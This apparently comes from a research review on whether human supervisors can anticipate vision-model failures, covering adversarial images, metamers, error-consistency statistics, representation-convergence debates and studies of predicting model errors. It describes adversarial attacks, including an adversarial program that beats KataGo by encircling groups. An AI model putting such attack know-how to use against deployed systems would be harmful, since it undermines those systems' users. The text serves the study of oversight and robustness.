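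These results partly contradict the inference of Ilyas and colleagues. People are sensitive to some of the fine structure that networks use, and in the same direction. But they score only about 2 points above chance, compared with 35 for the network, and the researchers could detect the human effect only by pooling many answers to a forced-choice question. When participants labeled single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

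The size of the effect on people also depends on which network is attacked. Veerabadran and colleagues used two kinds of network to alter photographs towards the same class, one convolutional and one based on self-attention, a newer design that can relate any part of an image to any other. Participants judged the self-attention version more like the target class on about 61% of trials. Those alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, which may be why people responded to them.

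### Whether people notice the changes

Researchers often assume that people can't see an alteration below some fixed size, commonly 8 or 16 steps. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some pictures had been altered flagged 42% of the altered ones at 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 crowd ratings of adversarial images made without a fixed limit on each pixel. The attacks that often fooled models were not the ones people found hardest to notice.

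A small change to an image can occasionally alter what people think it shows. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes attacks within the usual limit of 8 steps on a classifier that combines answers from several resolutions and network layers. One attack changed the classifier's label for a house to "road", and another changed its label for a sea to "mountain". When Fort showed the two pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of labels, most people made the same mistakes as the classifier. Benchmarks would count both as failures of the model, although people who see a road would presumably call "road" the right answer.

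Fort's demonstration is informal, with two pictures and no counts, and he was defending a classifier he had helped design. But it fits the results on self-attention networks, which also show that attacks on some models leave traces people can use. It also means that some published attack success rates may overstate how far a model has diverged from people.

### Images that only the model recognises

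In all the experiments so far, the network gives a label that people would not. Researchers can also search for images that a network labels correctly although people can no longer recognise them.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed images that produce nearly the same activity inside a network as a natural photograph. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activity matched at one chosen stage of processing. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. The activity then also matches at every later stage, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

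Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from the early stages, which closely resemble the original photograph, but worse at each later stage, and were near chance by the last stages. The result held for all ten vision networks in the main comparison, five of which were trained on larger image collections than the standard one. It also held for networks trained without labels, and for networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers people could not understand.

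Changes to the networks' training and design made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but no network's late-stage metamers became nearly as recognisable as natural images. People also recognised a network's metamers best when other networks could recognise them too. Much of what people cannot see in a metamer therefore seems to be specific to one network, like the quirks that Nakkiran exploited in his attacks.

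*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) changes a photograph as much as possible while keeping the network's correct label. The network still labelled small CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, with near-total confidence, when the change was about as large as the picture's own content. Five people who judged a sample of these pictures recognised 85% of the unaltered ones and 88% of the slightly altered ones, but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

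Borji calls this a pilot, with five people and 260 judgements, and the 8% is based on only 12 of those judgements. The network's 100% is also guaranteed, because the search looks for pictures whose label survives. More surprisingly, a second network of a different design labelled 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures correctly, but only 14.5% when random noise of the same strength replaced the deliberate change. The altered pictures therefore still held information that another network could use and the five people apparently could not. On larger photographs from ImageNet, a second network kept the original label only about 10% of the time, which suggests that much of the surviving information is specific to one network.

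A camera is unlikely to capture a metamer by accident, so these images provide little evidence about how often a system will fail in use. They do weaken an assumption an inspector might naturally make, that a correct and confident label means the picture contains something recognisable.

### Seeing a cue and foreseeing a failure

When prompted, people can pick up cues that resemble the ordinary look of things, such as a characteristic colour, a curved outline, a grid of repeated rectangles that suggests a keyboard, or a patch of noise that looks like a tiny version of the target object. They also respond very weakly to faint changes in a photograph, particularly along edges. They pick up nothing from some kinds of static, from metamers of a network's late stages, or, probably, from the change that made a network label the panda a gibbon.

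Even when people succeed in these experiments, their task is easier than a supervisor's. The researchers had already found images that a network labels strangely, told participants to expect surprising answers, and put the network's answer on a short list. A supervisor has to anticipate failures among images that mostly cause no trouble, and has to think of the wrong label unaided. Zhou and Firestone concede that people would be unlikely to identify the target class without some idea of the options, and say they could not tell in advance which images people would decipher.

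They answer that the options are often limited in practice. If a driver notices odd marks on the number of a speed limit sign, there are only a few other numbers a car's camera might read. This is a fair point, but in the closest experiment, which used altered digits, participants knew the answer was one of nine and agreed with the network 16% of the time, against 11% for guessing. The driver would also have to notice the marks.

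The results are a little more encouraging for audits, because an inspector who investigates a failure already knows which label the system gave. But most people who are told that a network called the orange curve a volcano could see why, and they could presumably also have seen why it was a lighter or a missile. A resemblance that an inspector finds after learning the label is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. A better check would be to hide the system's answer among labels that fit the picture equally well and see whether inspectors can still pick it out.

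Training might help people anticipate a network's answers. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, accuracy rose over the eight trials, which they take as a sign that people could learn to do this. But participants saw the same eight images on every trial, so some of the improvement may have come from ruling out images they had already matched.

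## How often people and models fail on the same images

A supervisor can seldom check every image a model handles, but she knows which images she finds hard. If the model failed on those same images, she could check them and leave the rest to the model. Error consistency measures the overlap between her errors and the model's, which accuracy scores do not show.

### Calculating error consistency

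Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the measure and the formula for it. Two observers label the same images, and we note only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their failures are unrelated, the expected agreement is

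$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where the first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their failures overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

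Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 images correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 76 images, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Each fails on 20 images, so they must both fail on 8, compared with 4 expected by chance. The model's other 12 failures are on images that the person labels correctly.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give another interpretation of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. The model in the example is as consistent with the person as a model that copied the person's success or failure on a quarter of the images.

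Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong label an observer gave. If a person calls a dog a cat and the model calls it a truck, that counts as agreement. A high kappa also doesn't prove that two observers use the same cues, since different methods can produce the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that reach the same result by different steps. A low kappa is better evidence of a difference, provided it isn't caused by the observers' accuracies or a small sample.

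### The effect of accuracy and sample size

Kappa still depends on accuracy after the chance correction. If one observer fails much less often than the other, they can't share many failures, which limits how high kappa can be. The table shows the maximum kappa for a person who gets 80 of 100 images right, assuming the person also fails on every image the model fails on.

| Images the model gets right | Failures shared with the person | Highest possible kappa |
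|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 of the model's 20 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 10 of 10 | 0.62 |
| 95 | 5 of 5 | 0.35 |
| 99 | 1 of 1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | none | 0.00 |

These models fail only on images that the person also gets wrong, yet kappa falls towards zero as the models become more accurate. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is zero whenever one observer is perfect. A very accurate model may therefore have a low kappa only because it is more accurate than people.

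Kappa is also noisy because it depends on a small number of failures. If the person and the model in the example shared 10 failures instead of 8, kappa would be 0.38, and with 6 it would be 0.13. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that with 400 images, the 95% interval around kappa was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and models in a well-known benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, and images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%.

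That benchmark, called model-vs-human, has 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals for the 52 models its creators had tested, and found that people were still clearly more consistent with one another than models were with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

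Nearly all the evidence comes from degraded pictures, because people and networks both sort ordinary photographs into broad categories correctly about 96% of the time, which leaves too few failures to compare.

### Measurements on distorted pictures

In the original study, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Kappa between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another.

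Later models score higher. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports model-vs-human scores of 0.28 for a large open version of CLIP and 0.31 for the image generator Imagen used as a classifier. Blurring the images first raises CLIP's score to 0.37.

Pictures from the web include blur and noise, so testing models trained on them with these distortions may partly measure familiarity. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of unrelated small pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches cut from other photographs. Each distortion has five strengths. Nineteen people sorted 11,400 of the distorted pictures into 16 categories, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The average person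 was right on 47.0% and the best person on 55.2%, while the best of the 58 models scored 67.5% on the full set.

Kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the paper's chart caption, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues note that older models had values in the same range on other images, and they conclude that the gains in accuracy have not made models more human-like. The difference in accuracy explains only part of why kappa was low, since kappa could still be as high as about 0.6 at accuracies of 47.0% and 67.5%. But only one person saw each picture, so the study doesn't show how consistent people would have been with one another. Li and colleagues also seem to have calculated kappa over all five distortion strengths together. If so, some of the overlap exists because people and models both do worse on stronger distortions.

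Some of the disagreement came from pictures that only the models got right. At the strongest setting, the pasted patches hid about 92% of the object, and some models still named it. Li and colleagues suspect that these models used the bits of background still visible.

### Silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one task, the models had to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 options. The human answers came from an earlier experiment, in which ten people were right 71.9% of the time. The average kappa between two of these people was 0.489, which serves as the human-human ceiling.

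Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The median for the other thirty was 78% of the ceiling. No model less accurate than the people reached the ceiling.

Eighty images is far below the thousand that Klein and colleagues recommend, although having ten people per image removes some of the noise in the human data. The four models reached the ceiling only in their point estimates, so the data don't show that they match or exceed human consistency. Kappa between individual people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some pairs of people were less consistent with each other than almost any model was with the group.

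Successive versions of Claude Opus also differed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.589, Opus 4.7 scored 0.329 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.389, though their accuracies were all between 77% and 82%. With so few images, some of this difference may be due to chance. If the differences are real, a supervisor who has learned where one version fails can't assume the next will fail in the same places.

Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy does not constrain kappa, so a low kappa can't be a by-product of high accuracy. This is too strong, given the limits described above. A model that is right on 85% of the silhouettes can't have a kappa above about 0.62 with a person who is right on 72%. Still, that limit is higher than the human-human ceiling of 0.489, so accuracy alone did not stop the other thirty models from reaching that ceiling.

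The study also tested how models group objects, using 500 sets of three photographs from which people had picked the odd one out. When people repeated the task, they matched the usual human choice 86.3% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched it 56.2% of the time, and always choosing the first photograph would have scored 39%. Several models resembled people in which silhouettes they missed but grouped objects quite differently.

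### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

One problem with averages over many distortions is that the settings aren't comparable. A given amount of blur may hardly bother people, while a given amount of noise makes the picture unrecognisable. Xu and colleagues put the distortions in model-vs-human on a common scale based on human accuracy. They convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 100%, and then calculate

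$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are the average converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. A score of −3 means that people do three standard deviations worse than normal. The scores fell into four groups, from nearly normal to so severe that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with models, because people who are guessing have no pattern of errors to match.

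They ranked 31 models by how close their agreement with people came to the agreement between people, counting both error consistency and how often a model and a person chose the same wrong label. Convolutional networks were more like people than vision transformers (networks built on self-attention) on mildly distorted pictures, but less like people on severely distorted ones, where their error consistency fell almost to zero for both blur and noise. (The paper's introduction states this the other way round, but its results and abstract agree with the order given here.) CLIP and similar models that learn from captions ranked high at both levels of distortion.

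Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually indicate the same label when a picture is only slightly degraded, so a network that relies on texture can fail on mostly the same images as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortion destroys the fine detail, and their errors then diverge. If they are right, a supervisor can't assume that a model that makes human-like errors on slightly blurred pictures will also make them in thick fog.

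On mildly distorted pictures, several models chose wrong labels similar to those people chose. On pictures with strongly reduced contrast, people and models largely failed on the same ones but gave different wrong answers. In that case, a supervisor might foresee that the model would fail, but not which wrong answer it would give.

### What a person's own difficulty tells an overseer

If a person and a model have the same error rate $q$, a supervisor can use kappa to calculate how often the model fails on the images that the person gets wrong and on those that the person gets right. The model fails on a share $q + \kappa(1-q)$ of the first group and a share $q(1-\kappa)$ of the second.

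In the example with 80% accuracy and a kappa of 0.25, the model fails on 40% of the images the supervisor would get wrong and 15% of those she would get right. Its overall failure rate is 20%, so it is only slightly less likely than average to fail on an image she would get right. If she checked only the 20 images in every 100 that she finds hard, she would catch 8 of the model's 20 failures, compared with 4 if she checked 20 images at random. At the same accuracy, she would catch about 6 with a kappa of 0.15 and about 11 with a kappa of 0.45, the two ends of the range from LAION-C.

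When the accuracies differ, kappa can be a poor guide to how often a model will surprise people. The next table shows the two shares for some of the models in the silhouette study, calculated from the accuracies and kappas that Athreya and Malladi report. SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on captions, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs.

| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people | Failure rate where a person fails | Failure rate where a person is right |
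|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 72% | 0.49 | 63% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 | 62% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 | 47% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.32 | 38% | 10% |
| SigLIP | 84% | 0.37 | 39% | 7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 0.22 | 39% | 18% |

SigLIP and Claude Sonnet 5 have kappas well short of human consistency, mostly because they recognised silhouettes that people missed. That is no problem for a supervisor who wants to foresee failures. On the silhouettes that a given person recognised, both models failed less often than another person did. ViT-B/16, by contrast, failed more often than another person would have on the silhouettes that people found easy. These percentages are based on few errors (SigLIP made only 13), but kappa alone is still not enough to judge how predictable a model is.

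These figures probably overstate how many of the model's failures a supervisor could anticipate by noticing which images she finds hard. The people in the silhouette experiment saw each image for a fifth of a second, and some of their failures came from that short viewing time. A supervisor who can look for as long as she likes will find fewer images hard.

On clear photographs it will flag hardly any. Suppose she is right on 99 of 100 images and the model on 95. She shares at most one of the model's five failures, and the other four are on images she gets right. The cow on the beach is a failure of this kind, and to foresee it she has to know which cues the model uses.

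## Whether more capable models come to see as people do

If models stopped using odd cues as they improved, supervisors would have less need to study a model's cues. Two well-known arguments, one about learners in general and one about neural networks, give some reason to expect this.

### Two claims of convergence

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis in online essays since about 2020. He defines an abstraction as a summary of part of the world that keeps only the information that matters at a distance. For example, a balloon holds a huge number of gas molecules, but almost everything about them that makes a difference across the room follows from the gas's temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth claims that most of the world can be summarized this briefly, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that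 a wide variety of learners will settle on roughly the same ones. If he is right, a capable vision model should end up with something close to the human category of cows, because knowing that part of a scene is a cow helps you predict how it will look and behave better than knowing that it is a brown shape on grass.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared representation of the world, and that they get closer to it as they become larger and more capable. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input, and similar inputs get similar lists. The claim is only about neural networks. They give three reasons for it. Few representations serve many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves a network fewer options. A larger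 network is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency seems to strengthen with size.

They derive a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data, it ends up with a representation $f$ in which, for any two observations $a$ and $b$,

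$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

The left side is the similarity of the two representations, $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ near $b$, $P(a)$ is the probability of finding $a$ at all, and $c$ is a constant. The network therefore represents two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance. If a camera and a written description both record every event without loss, the same events occur together in both records, so an image network and a text network learn the same similarities.

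Huh and colleagues concede that real pictures and captions lose information. A picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. They suggest that networks would then agree only to the extent that pictures and captions contain the same information.

Convergence may also fail to remove shortcuts. Networks learn to use grass as a cue for cows because the two often occur together. A network that had converged perfectly on similarities based on co-occurrence would still represent cows as similar to pastures.

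### The opposing view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI risk, expects much less overlap between AI and human concepts. In a 2022 essay on why advanced AI might be lethal, he argued that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that its thoughts would probably not translate well into human terms even if engineers could read them.

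Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's programme in 2023. They took the idea seriously but found that his theorems don't establish his hypothesis. The theorems describe information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, in some cases only in an idealised infinite limit. They don't show that a learner with limited data and computing power would represent that information, or that people's concepts match it. Chan, Lang and Jenner also thought the definitions were too loose and that there were too few experiments.

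Much of the debate conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether models grow more like one another, whether they grow more like people, and whether they give the properties they share with people the same weight that people do. Huh and colleagues mostly measure how similar models are to one another, but a supervisor who wants to foresee errors needs models that see as she does.

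### Likeness between models

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether the same things are neighbours in both. To compare an image network with a language network, they take $n$ pictures with captions. For each picture $i$, they find the $k$ pictures whose representations in the image network are most similar to it, a set we can call $A_i$. They then find the $k$ captions that the language network places closest to the caption of picture $i$, and call this set $B_i$. The score is the average overlap:

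$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same, and unrelated networks score about $k/n$. With the usual ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, that is about 0.01.

In a group of 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Agreement between vision and language models rose with the quality of the language model, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong or weak agreement.

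Part of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Their representations contain more numbers, which inflates some measures, and they have more layers, which gives researchers more pairs to search for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the score many times, and counted only the excess over what shuffled pairs could reach. On a measure of the overall arrangement of representations, the correlation between language models' capability and their similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. On the neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks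 converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also object to the neighbour measure. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on a car's neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger one, the image network can find cars in the same pose, while the language network finds captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. The mixed pair's score also stayed stable when the neighbourhood always covered the nearest 1% of the collection. Image and language networks thus agree about broad groups but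 arrange the members of each group differently.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the strongest models' agreement with vision models levelled off, and the trend line from the original models predicted that agreement worse than a flat average would have. On two of the older language benchmarks, the trend partly continued.

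In the most recent reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) defend the trend. They note that the usual captions come from Wikipedia and are short and noisy. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions of the pictures. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result concerns broad groups and doesn't answer the objection about fine structure. Even with good captions, the agreement score between an image model and a language model was a little above 0.3, well below the roughly 0.5 that two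 models of the same kind reach.

Vision models seem to be becoming more alike, which helps auditors because what they learn about one model may hold for another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. The agreement between vision and language also concerns distinctions that rarely cause trouble. For example, a classifier that misses a cow on a beach can usually tell cows from trucks.

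### Likeness to people

Huh and colleagues also offer some evidence about people. They calculated which colours occur together in photographs and which colour words occur together in text, and in both cases recovered roughly the arrangement that describes how people perceive colours. Colour has only a few dimensions, though, so objects are a harder test.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, who saw pictures of three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The objects came from 1,854 categories. The researchers calculated how similar a network's representations of the three pictures were, paired the two most similar, and counted the remaining picture as the network's choice. People don't always agree on the odd one out (with a knife, a table and a candelabra, any answer is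 defensible), so no method can predict every answer. An earlier study, in which 25 people judged each of 1,000 sets of three, put the best achievable score at 67.22%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately were hardly any better at predicting human choices. The correlation was 0.099, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in how well networks predicted those choices. Networks of different designs trained for the same objective predicted them about equally well, even when their accuracy differed a lot, but changing the objective for a single design made a considerable difference. Models trained on captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, were substantially closer to people. These results fit one of the reasons Huh and colleagues give for expecting models to converge, which is that broader training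 leaves fewer representations that will work. They go against the simpler idea that any improvement in skill brings a model closer to people.

These networks date from 2022 or earlier, while Athreya and Malladi's study covers commercial models from the last two years. The models had to group objects and pick the odd one out of three coloured marks. The human answers for the colour task came from 20 people's judgements of colour similarity. The table shows how often some of the models chose as people did in each task.

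| Model | Three objects | Three colours |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same position | 39% | 35% |
| CLIP | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.8% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.6% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.3% | 31.9% |

CLIP dates from 2021, and 13 of the 23 commercial models scored below it on objects. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, did about as well as GPT-5. There is no steady rise from older to newer versions either, although Claude Opus improved between 4.5 and 4.8. (These percentages are not comparable with Muttenthaler and colleagues', because here the target is the most common human answer and not one person's.)

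Some of the low scores are probably poor measures of perception. Athreya and Malladi gave the commercial models a numbered picture and asked for a number, while they compared CLIP's representations directly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored no better on objects than if it had always given the same number, but it named 82.5% of silhouettes correctly in the same study, so its low score may reflect how it handled the question. The scores do show that a supervisor can't infer from a model's general ability that it groups things as people do. She also can't infer this from its performance on a different grouping task, since the rankings of the 45 models agreed only weakly across the study's four tasks, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62.

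Models can also be uncertain about different images than people are. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated almost 20,000 handwritten digits near some network's boundary between two categories and collected answers from 246 people. For one standard network, the correlation between its uncertainty about a digit and people's disagreement about it was 0.08. Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74 and left accuracy on ordinary digits about the same. The 0.08 may understate the agreement on natural handwriting, because the researchers chose digits near the networks' boundaries. But the network's near-perfect accuracy on ordinary digits evidently wasn't enough to make its uncertainty match people's.

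### The weight of shared properties

A model might have all the properties people use to compare objects and still group objects differently, because it gives those properties different weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues found evidence for this. They learned a simple re-weighting of each network's representation from some of the human choices, and it substantially improved the prediction of choices about other objects, and of similarity judgements that other researchers had collected with a different task. Much of what people go by is therefore already in the networks. (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, from 2024, builds on the same kind of human data to train models.)

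The comparison of people and VGG-16 by Mahner and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The network's properties included basic shapes such as boxes and tubes, although networks of this kind mostly rely on texture when they label a picture. Others concerned food or technology, much as in people. But the network still favoured appearance, even more so in its earlier layers. Two raters had sorted the properties by eye, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a text model instead and got a similar pattern.

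A supervisor can more easily notice that a model lacks a property people use than that it gives the property a different weight. A model with different weights will still pass tests of whether it can tell animals from tools, or round things from square ones. The difference appears only when the properties conflict, as when a fox and a starfish share a background and the model has to decide which things to group together.

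### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs are a useful comparison because they clearly play well. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Beginners learn to watch for groups that are being surrounded.

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It mainly won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. The method also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, and a strong human player learned to win with it without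 a computer's help.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues reported testing three repairs: training on hand-made positions of the dangerous kind, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

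These Go programs handle surrounded groups correctly in almost every game, so it would be too strong to say that they lack the concept. Their version matches the human concept on ordinary positions but differs from it on ring-shaped groups. Someone who had watched KataGo play thousands of games would have had no reason to expect this. Several programs shared this weakness, which people don't have, so whether models resemble one another is a separate question from whether they resemble people.

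Go is a favourable setting for the hypothesis because it has exact rules and unlimited practice games, but KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had little exposure to human concepts. Vision models, by contrast, learn from labels and captions that people wrote. This should pull their categories towards human ones, and Muttenthaler and colleagues' results for models trained on captions suggest that it does.

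### From objects to values and intentions

Wentworth and Yudkowsky care about perception mainly as a clue to whether an advanced AI would share concepts such as harm, consent or a person's intentions. Replying to Wentworth in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised to find concepts such as electrons inside an AI, because they help to predict the natural world. He expected larger differences in concepts tied to action, and the largest in concepts that involve the system's view of itself. Vision experiments mostly test concepts that help to predict the natural world, so finding that models share broad object categories with people would not be evidence against his view.

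Divergence in perception is some evidence that models will also differ from people on concepts such as harm. If models trained on millions of labelled photographs still draw odd boundaries around lions and race cars, it seems optimistic to expect clean boundaries around harm, which has fewer agreed labels. But people write about harm and intentions constantly, and language models learn from that writing. An image classifier that learned to label cows without learning what people use them for is a poor guide to what a language model knows.

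Muttenthaler and colleagues' results offer slight evidence that networks are worse at representing concepts that depend on human practices. The networks they tested represented food and animals much as people do, but did badly with objects related to sport or royalty. A crown and a throne, for example, don't look alike but are connected by monarchy. The gap was widest for networks trained on ImageNet alone, so richer training may close it.

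Agreement with people is also harder to define for values. In the odd-one-out task, researchers could measure how far people agree with one another and use that as the ceiling. For contested moral categories, the ceiling would be lower and would depend on whom the researchers asked. Wentworth has raised a related difficulty, that people's values are defined in terms of their own picture of the world rather than anything a sensor records. An AI with a different picture might contain nothing for those values to refer to.

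All of these experiments test how a model sorts things, not what it would do with the categories. A system could sort kind acts from cruel ones exactly as people do and still ignore the difference when making decisions.

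## Whether people can anticipate when a vision model will fail

A supervisor could accept a vision model that categorizes images differently than she does if she had a good mental model of it, meaning a working idea of when it will be right and when it will be wrong. Researchers can test people's mental models directly by showing them an input, hiding the system's answer, and asking whether that answer will be correct. This test is closer to a supervisor's job than guessing labels for adversarial images, where participants knew to expect strange answers.

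### The failure-prediction test

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people could predict when a model would correctly answer questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?" The model answered 62.2% of a standard set of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for people. The 88 participants, who knew only that the model was an AI trained to answer questions about images, judged 1,000 image-question pairs, and 59.88% of their predictions were correct. Predicting success every time would have been right 61.52% of the time, because the model answered that share of the questions correctly.

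Always predicting success catches no failures, so the researchers also scored predictions with the model's successes and failures weighted equally. On that measure, always predicting success scores 50%, and the participants scored 54.24%. Together, the two sets of figures imply that people expected failure on about 30% of the questions the model got wrong and about 21% of those it got right. A supervisor who predicted failures only as well as the participants, and checked only the answers she expected to be wrong, would miss about 70% of the errors.

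Participants were too optimistic, expecting the model to succeed on 75.46% of the pairs. They often expected it to get questions about numbers right, but it was bad at counting the people in a photograph, which is easy for a person.

In a harder version, people had to predict the model's exact answer. The researchers paired 300 of the 1,000 images with random questions, because such models answer even when the question doesn't fit the image. The 173 participants were right 24.81% of the time, compared with 15.79% for always predicting "yes", the model's most common answer.

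### Practice with feedback

People's predictions improved quickly when they could see how the model had done. In a second experiment, each participant answered the same question about 100 images. For the first 50, some participants learned after each prediction whether the model had been right. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| Prediction task | One fixed prediction per question | No feedback | Feedback on 50 images |
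|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 58.29% | 62.66% | about 75.8% |
| What exactly will it answer? | 31.43% | 21.27% | 51.11% |

The fixed prediction in the first row is always "right", and in the second it is the model's most common answer to that question.

Participants had picked up some regularities that were odd but simple enough to state in a sentence each. The model tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the weather in the picture. When asked the time, it gave periods such as "daytime" rather than clock times. Its counts of people depended more on the general layout of a scene than on how many people were in it.

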